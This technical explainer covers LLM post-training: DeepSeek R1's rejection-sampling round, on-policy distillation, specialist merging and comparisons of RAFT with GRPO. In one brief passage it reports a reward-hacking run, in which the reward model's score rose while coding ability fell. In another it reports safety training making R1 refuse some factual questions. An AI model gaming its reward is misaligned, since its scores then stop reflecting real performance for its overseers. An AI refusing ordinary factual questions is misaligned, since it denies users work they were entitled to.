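Published summaries differ on which model DeepSeek trained on these examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, identifies it as the checkpoint from the end of the first RL stage. *VERIRL* (2025), a paper on generating code for hardware design, identifies it as V3-Base. Lambert's summary could mean either.

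DeepSeek's own text shows that the later SFT stage started from V3-Base. The introduction to the first version says the company used the new data to "retrain the DeepSeek-V3-Base model". The training settings in the second version list V3-Base as the starting point for both the cold start and the later SFT stage, with two to three passes through the data each time. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describes its own round as following DeepSeek's, and that round also restarts from the pretraining checkpoint.

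Dev3 therefore has none of Dev2's weights, and whatever Dev2 had learned from RL could reach it only through the text of the selected answers. STaR, ReST-EM and Meta's rounds also started again from a pretrained model, but DeepSeek, unlike them, risked losing the results of an expensive RL run if training on the selected answers did not reproduce them.

DeepSeek doesn't explain why it took that risk. One likely reason is that RL had moved the policy a long way. DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest policy, so the penalty limited how fast the model moved more than how far. Starting again from V3-Base discarded any side effects of RL that didn't show up in the filtered answers. It also let DeepSeek teach reasoning and general tasks together. Fine-tuning Dev2 on the general data alone might have weakened the reasoning it had just learned.

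### What each stage changed

The table shows scores on five benchmarks through the pipeline, with V3 for comparison. Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages, IF-Eval tests whether answers follow explicit format instructions, C-Eval is a set of Chinese exam questions, and DROP tests reading comprehension.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | Dev2 (before the round) | Dev3 (after the round) | R1 (after final RL) |
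|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6 | 12.2 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | 86.1 | 46.6 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| C-Eval | 86.5 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
| DROP | 91.6 | 89.1 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |

The pipeline twice trained a model on reasoning examples written by another, with very different results. After the cold start, Dev1 scored 59.0 on AIME, well below the 77.9 of R1-Zero, which had written its examples. The first RL stage raised the score to 74.0, producing Dev2. After the round, Dev3 scored 78.1, above Dev2, which had written most of its examples. The difference is probably mainly due to the number of examples, a few thousand in the cold start and more than 600,000 in the round, although rewriting the cold-start answers may also have lowered Dev1's score. Even the few thousand examples closed about 70% of the gap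 between the base model's 15.6 and R1-Zero's score.

A student can outperform its teacher here because it is trained only on the teacher's correct answers. Dev2 got about a quarter of its AIME answers wrong, and the filter removed mistakes of that kind from the training set. But the 4.1-point gain on AIME is small, equal to about 1.2 of the test's 30 problems. DeepSeek averaged the score over 64 answers per problem, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but a different set of 30 problems could easily give a larger gain or none.

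Results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, are similar and are also broken down by difficulty. The models before and after the round both solved every easy problem. The round raised accuracy on hard problems from 30.4% to 33.2% and left accuracy on medium problems almost unchanged, at 81.8% before and 81.4% after. A filter that favors easy prompts might be expected to produce the opposite pattern. The first RL stage had produced larger gains on both hard problems, from 23.2% to 30.4%, and medium ones, from 73.3% to 81.8%.

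The largest change in the table is the round's 19-point gain on Aider-Polyglot. DeepSeek attributes this gain, and an improvement on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, to the non-reasoning and code-engineering data it added. If so, much of the improvement on these benchmarks had little to do with rejection sampling. V3 already scored 49.6 on Aider-Polyglot and 86.1 on IF-Eval, so the data from V3 may simply have restored abilities in Dev3 that the reasoning-only stages had not developed.

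V3's data may also explain one of the losses. C-Eval fell from 91.9 in Dev2 to 86.4 in Dev3, almost the same as V3's 86.5 and below the 90.1 that DeepSeek reports for the base model. Dev3 seems to have learned to answer exam questions as V3 does rather than as Dev2 does. This doesn't explain the loss on DROP, where V3 scored higher than both Dev2 and Dev3. Neither loss is forgetting in the usual sense, because Dev3 was trained from the base model. The selected examples either failed to teach Dev3 something Dev2 had learned or taught it a worse habit instead.

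The final RL stage reversed both losses and produced the largest gains in answers to ordinary requests. AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and ArenaHard, which also uses a language model to compare answers, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning and added reward models for general prompts. It scored helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, and harmlessness on the whole response. Part of the gain may reflect preferences that DeepSeek's reward models share with the benchmarks' judge. DeepSeek avoided one common distortion, the preference for longer answers, by giving the judge only R1's summaries, which are short.

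DeepSeek reports a training run at this stage in which the helpfulness reward model's score kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, a clear case of reward hacking. R1 also scores below V3 on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to safety training that made the model refuse some questions.

R1-Zero already reasoned well but was awkward to use. The extra stages in R1's pipeline produced a more usable assistant and a much better programmer, but they did not improve reasoning across the board. R1 scores far higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 (87.6 against 24.7) and has a much higher Codeforces rating in competitive programming (2,029 against 1,444). On AIME the two are less than two points apart. R1-Zero does better on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (75.8 against 71.5), and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1 against 78.8).

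DeepSeek argues that its pipeline needs both RL and SFT because RL finds ways of reasoning that human examples don't contain, while SFT covers tasks such as creative writing, where a reliable reward is hard to define. This is a good argument for including the 178,000 general examples but a weaker one for including the rejection-sampled reasoning data. That data was necessary because DeepSeek restarted from V3-Base, which would otherwise have had to learn to reason from scratch.

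To isolate the round's effect, DeepSeek would have needed at least one more model, such as Dev2 taken straight into the final RL stage or V3-Base trained on the selected reasoning examples without the general ones, but it reports neither. The stage scores are still better evidence than Meta's, because DeepSeek didn't add new preference data or improve the reward model between Dev2 and Dev3. Only the starting weights and the training set changed, though the scores don't show how much of the training set's effect came from filtering and how much from adding V3's data.

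### What the stages cost

DeepSeek reports its costs in hours on H800 GPUs, which it prices at $2 each.

| Part of the project | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Creating the data took about 3% of the total, or little more than a cent per example in the final set, including the examples DeepSeek reused from V3. This figure covers both the cold-start data and the 800,000 examples, and DeepSeek doesn't divide it between them. The 41,000 GPU hours for R1 equal about 80 hours on 512 GPUs. DeepSeek doesn't break these down by stage either, so one can't compare the cost of fine-tuning Dev3 with the cost of either RL stage. The totals also exclude the pretraining of V3-Base.

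Collecting the data took few draws per usable example because RL had already trained the policy to answer correctly most of the time. When sampling continues until the first correct answer, a prompt with a 75% pass rate takes 1.3 draws on average, while one with a 15% pass rate takes 6.7. Those rates are close to the AIME scores of Dev2 and of the base model before RL, respectively. Sampling from the base model would also have produced shorter and less careful reasoning, however many draws DeepSeek took.

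### Six small models trained on the same data

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six openly available models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. This distillation used SFT alone, for two to three epochs.

Dev3 and the six small models were fine-tuned on the same data set. DeepSeek describes the small models as distilled from R1, but by its own account the reasoning examples came from the checkpoint at the end of the first RL stage, before R1 existed, and many of the general examples came from V3. On AIME, Dev3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 78.1, and the small models scored between 28.9 and 72.6.

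For comparison, DeepSeek ran RL directly on Qwen2.5-32B, the model from which it trained its 32-billion-parameter student. The run used mathematics, code and science problems and lasted more than 10,000 steps. At each step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of over 5 million answers.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
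| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distillation | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Distillation | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

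The distilled 32B model beat the RL-trained one on every test, by 25.6 points on AIME. The distilled 14B model also scored higher than the RL-trained 32B model. DeepSeek concludes that RL on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. It adds that going beyond the best existing models may still require larger base models and more RL.

The distilled model learned from a teacher twenty times its size that had already been trained with large-scale RL, while the RL-trained model learned only from its own attempts, so the comparison does not show whether rejection-sampling fine-tuning is better than RL. A fair test of the round would have Qwen2.5-32B sample, filter and train on its own answers, but DeepSeek did not run one. The result does show that reasoning learned through RL on a large model can be transferred to a much smaller one through a fixed set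 of filtered answers.

Two smaller experiments tested RL alone on small models. In early work, DeepSeek tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither made meaningful progress on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose that model because it predates OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, and so could not have learned long reasoning from o1's output. The distilled 7B model scored much higher, at 55.5%, but it started from a newer version of the same base.

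DeepSeek found that applying RL to the distilled models brought significant further gains, but it released only the SFT versions and left the RL to others. When RL follows distillation, the filtered data gives the small model a better starting point, as the rejection-sampling round did for R1.

### Software engineering, where scoring is slow

R1 improved only modestly on V3 in software engineering, resolving 49.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified against V3's 42.0%. DeepSeek attributes this to slow evaluation. Scoring a fix requires setting up the project and running its tests, which slowed RL so much that DeepSeek did little of it on software-engineering tasks. For future versions, DeepSeek proposed either rejection sampling on software-engineering data or running the evaluations asynchronously during RL.

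The first proposal works because a rejection-sampling round waits for scores only once, whereas RL needs the scores from each step before it can update the policy and take the next. If each of 10,000 RL steps had to wait ten minutes for a test suite, the waiting alone would last more than two months. In a rejection-sampling round, one frozen model generates all the answers, so the developer can run every test suite in parallel. But the policy can't learn from any of the results until the whole batch is finished.

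Asynchronous evaluation addresses the same delay within RL. DeepSeek's training system already ran its rule-based checks while other parts of the step were under way, which hides the delay if the checks finish before the rest of the step. If they take longer, training has to update the policy before the scores arrive. The policy then learns from answers generated by an older version, so RL loses some of the freshness that distinguishes it from a round.

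## Where other developers put the round, and what on-policy distillation has replaced

DeepSeek's order of stages for R1 became a template, but developers now fine-tune on filtered answers at several points in post-training. Some do it before RL and some between two RL stages, as DeepSeek did. Others use it to merge specialists, which are copies of a model each trained by RL on one domain, such as coding or web browsing.

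Three papers from 2026 describe these steps in detail. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* covers Tencent's model for physical-world agents. *MintAct*, by Gao, Tian and colleagues, presents Apple's models for operating phones, desktop computers and websites. *K2-Horizon* documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

| Project and step | Who wrote the answers | Filter | Amount of data | Position | Model fine-tuned |
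|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, warm-up | Larger or more specialized models | A judge model, plus checks of the final state for tool use | About 178,000 trajectories | Before RL | A model already trained on single steps |
| *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* | The model after its first RL stage | Reward threshold, critic of the reasoning, agreement among samples | About 1 million answers | Between two RL stages | The pretraining checkpoint |
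| Gao and colleagues, merging | Four RL specialists | A judge model | About 90,000 trajectories | Between specialist RL and joint RL | The warm-up model |
| *K2-Horizon*, largest model | Mainly DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 | None at first, then correct trajectories only | 330 billion tokens | After RL | The merged specialists |

A trajectory is the full record of an attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning, its actions and the output it received after each one.

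### Warming up for RL

A model learns little from RL on a task it always fails. Gao and colleagues discard any group of attempts that all succeed or all fail, because such a group gives GRPO no signal. Their starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 3.1% on MM-ToolSandBox, a benchmark in which a model uses software tools in conversations that include images. If every task had that success rate, 78% of groups of eight attempts would fail entirely. The warm-up raised the score to 19.8%, which would reduce that share to 17%.

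The trajectories for the warm-up came from other models, so this step is distillation. For websites, a 32-billion-parameter model attempted the tasks and a vision-language model judged the results, which left about 51,700 successes. For tool use, proprietary models wrote the trajectories, and each had to pass two tests. A judge compared it with a rubric for the task, and a program checked that the simulated apps ended in the right state. The state check catches attempts that sound successful but changed nothing.

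On phone tasks, the teacher's actions were good but its reasoning was thin. Gao and colleagues therefore showed another model each step along with the correct action and had it write the reasoning, a method similar to STaR's rationalization. They call the richer reasoning vital.

A warm-up isn't always necessary. In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-VL-8B by RL in synthetic phone and desktop environments, without demonstrations. Its score on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, rose from 47.6% to 60.3%, compared with 63.8% for the warm-up alone.

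Other developers use a warm-up of a different size or say less about it. Tencent included only a few tens of thousands of reasoning examples before the first RL stage, to teach the format rather than the content. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a broad corpus of public data and synthetic trajectories, filtered with rules, test runs and model graders before any RL. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the model's SFT and first RL stage follow established recipes but doesn't describe the data, so readers can't tell whether the SFT set contained rejection-sampled answers.

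### Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0: a million answers between two RL stages

Tencent's model has about 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. It answers questions a robot might need answered about images and video, such as where to grip a mug or which way to turn. Tencent's SFT data already contained many such questions with answers but no reasoning. Tencent used the rejection-sampling round to turn part of this pool into reasoning examples, with the model from the first RL stage writing four answers to each question.

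Tencent put each answer through three filters. The first reused the reward from RL and required a minimum score, set separately for each type of task. For many tasks this reward is a number between 0 and 1 rather than just right or wrong. In pointing tasks, for example, it falls steadily with distance from the target. A language model then rejected reasoning that was incoherent, repetitive or unconnected to the image. Finally, Tencent favored questions on which the samples agreed, because agreement suggests that a correct answer was not a lucky guess.

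The third filter addresses a weakness of multiple-choice questions, but it also favors easy questions. If it required all four answers to be correct, a question with a 90% pass rate would survive 66% of the time and one with a 50% pass rate only 6% of the time. If it required at least one correct answer out of four, the second question would survive 94% of the time. The word "favored" suggests a softer rule than requiring all four, but such a rule would still select for easier questions. For RL, Tencent did the opposite and looked for questions near the limit of the model's ability.

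Tencent gives a clearer reason than DeepSeek did for restarting from the pretraining checkpoint. It says that the policy's answers cover a narrow range by the end of RL, and that further fine-tuning of the same weights would keep them narrow. Tencent trained the fresh model on the million reasoning examples and the remaining direct answers together, so it could still respond briefly when a question didn't need reasoning. Tencent ran the cycle once and found that sufficient.

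In the second RL stage, Tencent again split the model into specialists, training two from the model that the round had produced and then combining their weights. One specialist handled tasks such as pointing and estimating distance, which reward precision and favor short answers. The other handled planning and multiple-choice questions, which tend to benefit from longer reasoning.

The finished model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, against 61.2 for Qwen3.6-A3B, the strongest competitor of similar active size, and 57.2 for Tencent's own smaller predecessor. These scores are little evidence of the round's effect, because Tencent's evaluation doesn't include a version trained without it.

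### MintAct: merging four specialists through their trajectories

A specialist is a better source of training data than the model it started from. *K2-Horizon* reports that, during RL with 32 attempts at each task, an office-work specialist's average pass rate rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and the share of tasks on which all 32 attempts failed fell from 9.3% to 1.9%. Sampling after RL, as in R1's round, therefore means rejecting fewer samples.

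Gao and colleagues used this to build one model from four specialists. They trained the specialists by RL from their 8-billion-parameter warm-up model, one copy each for phone, desktop, web and tool-use tasks. Each specialist then attempted the tasks in its domain's SFT set, once per task for phone, desktop and web, and four times per task for tool use, where successes were rarer. The judge removed the failures, leaving about 37,800 phone, 21,000 desktop, 7,000 web and 24,000 tool-use trajectories. They then trained the warm-up model on these for one epoch, at less than a third of the earlier learning rate. Each domain supplied a quarter of the training examples, so a web trajectory counted more than five times as much as a phone trajectory.

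They then ran joint RL on phone and desktop tasks only, and repeated this directly from the warm-up model, without the round. The table gives scores for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Warm-up model | Specialist for that domain | After the round | Round, then joint RL | Joint RL without the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 63.8 | 67.8 | 68.1 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
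| OSWorld-Verified (desktop) | 42.6 | 49.2 | 43.1 | 48.9 | 48.3 |
| Weblica (web) | 57.5 | 77.1 | 72.8 | 74.7 | 60.8 |
| Online-Mind2Web (web) | 30.0 | 39.8 | 36.3 | 39.1 | 32.8 |
| MM-ToolSandBox (tool use) | 19.8 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 24.5 | 19.8 |

The round transferred all of the phone specialist's gain and most of the web specialist's, but only 0.5 points of the desktop specialist's 6.6-point gain. Gao and colleagues say the merged model matches each specialist on its own domain, which isn't true for desktop tasks. They don't explain the failure, but a shortage of examples seems an unlikely cause, because the web domain had a third as many and did far better. The smaller models show the same weakness. The round raised the 2-billion-parameter model's AndroidWorld score from 44.8 to 55.7, but its OSWorld-Verified score only from 31.0 to 31.6.

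The last two columns come close to the comparison missing from Meta's and DeepSeek's papers, since they show the same joint RL with and without a preceding round. On phone and desktop tasks, which joint RL covered, the round changed scores by less than a point, which could be chance. On the web and tool-use benchmarks, it raised them by 4.7 to 13.9 points. In this project, the round was therefore mainly useful for adding skills that the later RL stage didn't train. Including the round also took more training, because it required first training the web and tool-use specialists by RL. A fairer test would have put the same effort into joint RL in all four domains.

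### K2-Horizon: merging weights and borrowing answers

The K2-Horizon team also trained specialists for its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, but merged them by combining their weights directly, without generating any answers. The five specialists covered search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. A plain average would shrink a change that only one specialist had made to a fifth of its size. For most weights, the team therefore averaged only over the specialists that had changed the weight, so a change made by a single specialist kept its full size. It used a more elaborate method for the parts of the network that process every token.

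The merge took a few minutes. The merged model scored 68.1 on the search benchmark BrowseComp, compared with 62.5 for the search specialist and 59.2 for the model before RL. On a benchmark of simulated banking service, the merged model kept only part of the specialist's gain, scoring 19.5 compared with 24.0 for the specialist and 11.0 for the model before RL. The team preferred training separate specialists to running RL on all domains at once because a mixed run can improve one domain while making another worse. Separate runs also let different teams work on different computing clusters.

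Afterwards, the team looked for remaining gaps, such as unfamiliar formats in the software around the model, and fine-tuned the model on trajectories generated mainly by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. This SFT stage used 330 billion tokens, at least 25 times as many as DeepSeek used in the corresponding stage for R1, even counting repeated passes. It took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 for RL.

For the first 280 billion tokens, the team kept both correct and incorrect trajectories. For the last 50 billion, while the learning rate fell, it replayed only the correct ones. The largest K2-Horizon model therefore has a filtered stage after RL, but the filter selects from other models' answers rather than the model's own. Imitating another model can help even without a filter, as it did for Slinko and colleagues' student.

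The K2-Horizon team skipped this fine-tuning for its smallest model, which has 0.9 billion parameters. The team merged the specialists' weights and then refined the merged model by on-policy distillation.

### DeepSeek replaces a stage of RL

For V3.2 (2025), DeepSeek still trained a specialist model for each of several domains, used data from the specialists to train a single model, and then ran mixed RL, a stage covering several kinds of task at once. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) lists V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Omni among recent models built by distilling specialists into a generalist.

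DeepSeek replaced mixed RL with on-policy distillation in V4, which it released as a preview in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained more than ten teacher models by fine-tuning and RL, then used them to train one student model on the student's own answers. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a technical blog post dated 26 April, also describes the method.

DeepSeek may also have given up fine-tuning on the specialists' answers, but this is less certain. In the model card, DeepSeek lists two stages, training specialists and consolidating them by on-policy distillation, with nothing in between. But in the report, DeepSeek calls on-policy distillation the "primary technique" for merging, so it may have used others too. Each specialist also still begins with SFT, on data that may include filtered answers.

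DeepSeek was not the first to merge specialists through on-policy distillation. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same use in MiMo-V2-Flash, whose technical report dates from January 2026. Solar Open 2 merges twelve specialists this way. InfiX-V1 creates the student by merging the weights of its SFT models, then distills the RL specialists into it.

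DeepSeek says the method largely avoids the losses that developers often see with weight merging and mixed RL, but gives no figures. K2-Horizon's results suggest that weight merging can also work well, at least with five specialists rather than more than ten.

### How on-policy distillation works

One step of training goes as follows:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The specialist for that kind of prompt reads the answer and computes, at each position, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
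3. Training adjusts the student to bring its own probabilities closer to the specialist's at those positions.

DeepSeek writes the objective, which training makes as small as possible, as

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ is the *i*th specialist and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. For a single specialist and prompt, the KL divergence expands to

E_{y∼π_θ} [ Σₜ KL( π_θ(·|hₜ) ‖ π_E(·|hₜ) ) ]

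where hₜ is the prompt plus the part of the answer written before position *t*. The expectation is over the student's answers, which makes the method on-policy.

This form is called reverse KL because the student comes first. SFT on a specialist's filtered answers reduces KL(*q* ‖ π_θ) instead, where *q* is the specialist's distribution restricted to the answers that passed the filter. The order matters because KL divergence averages over the first distribution. For simplicity, the examples below have two possible continuations and no filter.

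| Situation | Student's probabilities | Specialist's probabilities | KL in SFT's direction | KL in on-policy distillation's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist uses two good openings equally often, and the student nearly always uses the first | 99%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 1.61 nats | 0.64 nats |
| The student makes a mistake half the time, and the specialist almost never does | 50%, 50% | 1%, 99% | 0.64 nats | 1.61 nats |

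SFT minimizes the forward KL, which penalizes the student most for failing to write things the specialist writes, whereas the reverse KL penalizes it most for writing things the specialist would avoid. If the specialist uses two openings equally often and the student rarely uses the second, the reverse KL stays at or below 0.69 nats, while the forward KL grows without limit as the student's use of the second opening approaches zero.

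### Why it should forget less than SFT on a teacher's answers

The first reason follows from the table. In on-policy distillation, a student that already has one good way of solving a problem is under less pressure to learn the specialist's other ways. SFT trains it to reproduce the wording and style of every selected answer, including habits unrelated to the skill.

The choice of training text also matters. The specialist and the student often come from the same base model, so they assign similar probabilities at many positions in the student's own answer, and training on those positions barely changes the weights. A specialist's answer may contain many tokens to which the student assigns low probability, and SFT raises the probability of all of them.

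On-policy distillation also trains the student in the situations it will face in use. After an early mistake, a student has to continue from text that a specialist would rarely have written, so a set of specialist answers contains few examples of how to recover. Tencent dealt with this problem in its navigation data by using a method long known in robotics. A program that knew the shortest route first demonstrated it. Then the partly trained model took some of the steps itself, and Tencent recorded what the program would have done at every point reached, including those reached by a wrong turn. On-policy distillation does the same for text, with the specialist in place of the route-finding program.

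These are reasons to expect less forgetting, but they alone don't establish how large the difference is. On-policy distillation also has a drawback, which is that it doesn't filter out wrong answers. If the specialist makes a certain mistake a fifth of the time, a student that matches it perfectly will too. A filtered training set, like the one in R1's round, leaves those answers out. A developer can restore a check on correctness by adding a reward for the result. According to the survey, MiMo-V2-Flash's method can mix such rewards with the specialists' token probabilities.

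### What it costs

In a rejection-sampling round, each specialist model generates its answers once. The developer can then shut it down and still filter, inspect and reuse the text. On-policy distillation needs the specialists throughout training, because the student keeps generating new answers for them to score.

Reading an answer takes less compute than writing one but produces much more output. V4's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, and the specialist assigns a probability to each of them at every position. An answer of a million tokens, the longest V4 supports, therefore yields at least 100 billion numbers, or about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each.

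Earlier implementations avoided this by looking only at the token the student wrote. They took the logarithm of the ratio of the specialist's probability for that token to the student's, and used it as the token's advantage in an ordinary RL algorithm. In the second row of the table, this gives +0.68 for the correct continuation and −3.91 for the mistake. The average is −1.61, the negative of the reverse KL, so the method is right on average, but each sample is far from that average. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable and compared the full distributions instead.

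To make that practical, DeepSeek stores a specialist's last internal state at each position and reconstructs the probabilities from it when the student trains. This takes much less space than storing the probabilities, because the internal state is much smaller than the vocabulary. In K2-Horizon's largest model, for instance, the state has 6,144 numbers and the vocabulary has 250,624 tokens. DeepSeek keeps the specialists' weights in shared storage and loads them when needed. It also sorts the training examples by specialist, so it has to load each specialist's layer for turning internal states into probabilities only once per small batch.

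Interruptions during generation can bias the training data. If a hardware failure or a more urgent job stops an answer partway, restarting it from the beginning favors short answers, because long ones are more likely to be interrupted. DeepSeek therefore saves each token as the student generates it and resumes from the last one saved. The same bias would affect a rejection-sampling round that restarted or discarded interrupted answers, even though such a round doesn't need updated weights during generation.

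Any model can also learn from text, whereas comparing probabilities token by token requires the student and the specialist to divide text into compatible tokens. DeepSeek could therefore fine-tune Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, and the K2-Horizon team could use text from two other companies' models. Apple's proprietary tool-use teachers also supplied trajectories that another model could imitate. On-policy distillation suits a developer that has trained its own specialists from a common base, but filtered answers remain simpler to use when the teacher belongs to someone else.

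### Performance outside the training distribution

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested whether a student keeps its other abilities and acquires the specialist's more general ones. In their mathematics experiments, students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on tasks like those used in distillation (in-distribution). On harder or different tasks (out-of-distribution), they scored 2% to 16% below the model they had started from.

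In a small preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on synthetic arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. They trained one copy as a teacher by RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, then distilled it into another copy of the pretrained model. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, the student acquired 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement. The teacher also improved on problems with 15 to 17 operations, which neither model had trained on, but the student acquired only 76% to 86% of that improvement.

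The main experiments used Qwen3-8B as both the student and the starting point for the teachers. Three teachers each trained by RL on one mathematics data set, ranging from the easy GSM8K to harder competition problems. Out of distribution, the students scored an average of 8.6 points below Qwen3-8B, while the teachers scored 11.4 points below it. When Wang and colleagues combined several teachers, the student lost 11.2 points, compared with 15.7 for a model trained by mixed RL on the same data. On-policy distillation therefore did less damage than RL, and in the single-teacher experiments its changes to the weights were 55% as large.

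The definition of out-of-distribution makes part of this result less surprising. Wang and colleagues counted a mathematics benchmark as in-distribution if all three RL teachers kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it. GSM8K and MATH500 qualified, while AMC23 and two years of AIME did not. At least one teacher had therefore got worse on every out-of-distribution benchmark, so the definition guarantees some forgetting by the teachers. The division does match the difficulty of the problems, and thresholds of 95%, 96% and 98% produce the same division.

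This objection applies less to an experiment with a stronger teacher, Qwen3-32B. That model did better than Qwen3-8B on most of the benchmarks, including the hard ones, yet its students still scored 3.7% below Qwen3-8B out of distribution. The choice of prompts seems to explain much of the loss. When Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the GSM8K prompts with more varied mathematics problems, the student beat Qwen3-8B on all five benchmarks. This suggests the danger is greatest for developers that distill on narrow or easy prompts. The prompts for a commercial model are presumably much broader, although the team reports that a smaller test on a 235-billion-parameter model also showed a substantial problem.

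Combining skills was harder than learning them separately. One student learned to code from one teacher and to handle long documents from another, and improved on benchmarks for each skill. But on a benchmark of questions about long programs, it scored 44, no better than before, while its teachers scored 50 and 58. Across three such combinations, students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher. Mixed RL produced a similar gap, so the difficulty isn't specific to on-policy distillation.

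Wang and colleagues partly repaired the forgetting with replay, as Meta had done when Llama 2 became worse at rhyming. They mixed in coding prompts for which the original Qwen3-8B was the teacher, which also trained the student to behave as it had before. For a student distilled on GSM8K, replay raised the AIME 2025 score by 6.7 points, to slightly above the original model's, and lowered the GSM8K score by 0.2 points. It improved five of eight out-of-distribution scores.

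The main experiments compare on-policy distillation with the original model, the teachers and mixed RL, but not with a student trained by SFT on the teachers' filtered answers. They therefore show that on-policy distillation forgets less than RL, but they don't test its expected advantage over a rejection-sampling round. A direct test would train both students with the same specialist teachers, prompts and compute budget, then measure them on tasks outside the training set.

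## Choosing between rejection sampling and full RL: the controlled comparisons

Developers rarely compare rejection-sampling fine-tuning with full RL using the same starting model, prompts and scorer. *DeepSeekMath*, in which GRPO beat an online version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, is an exception. Most of the other evidence comes from academic groups, who use smaller models and tasks with a verifier. Their results disagree, but much of the disagreement comes from how each group set up rejection sampling.

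### The case for the simpler method

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Xiong, Yao and colleagues trained two models on NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems with known answers. In each iteration, the current model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT used a verifier to score the answers and normally kept all the correct ones. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

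| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ restores the ratio of new to old probabilities that ordinary SFT leaves out, and clips it as PPO does. Restoring the ratio without clipping gave worse results than plain RAFT. RAFT++ scored 0.2 points below GRPO on the Qwen model and 0.8 below on the Llama model. The paper gives one score per method, with no spread across repeated runs, so gaps this small could be due to chance.

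RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. RAFT++ slowed as the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, settled at a low level. A model that keeps writing similar answers finds few new solutions to learn from. When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, the Llama model's entropy stayed higher and its later results improved. So training on wrong answers helps GRPO partly by keeping its answers varied, and a developer can get some of that variety by raising this limit instead.

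Xiong and colleagues also investigated why GRPO beats basic REINFORCE. Their REINFORCE gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, with no baseline. If all four answers to a prompt are wrong, training lowers the probability of each without indicating a better one. Dropping such prompts produced the largest gain in training reward, while dropping prompts with only correct answers did little. They conclude that GRPO beats REINFORCE mainly because it ignores all-wrong prompts. RAFT, a rejection-sampling method, ignores them too, so this can't be an advantage of GRPO over RAFT.

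Another of their results doesn't fit that explanation well. Subtracting the group's average reward also gives all-wrong prompts zero weight, but the REINFORCE variant that made only this change earned no more reward than plain REINFORCE and drifted further from the starting model. The harm also depends on scoring wrong answers as −1. If they scored 0, REINFORCE would ignore all-wrong prompts and become much the same as RAFT, which *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes as REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0.

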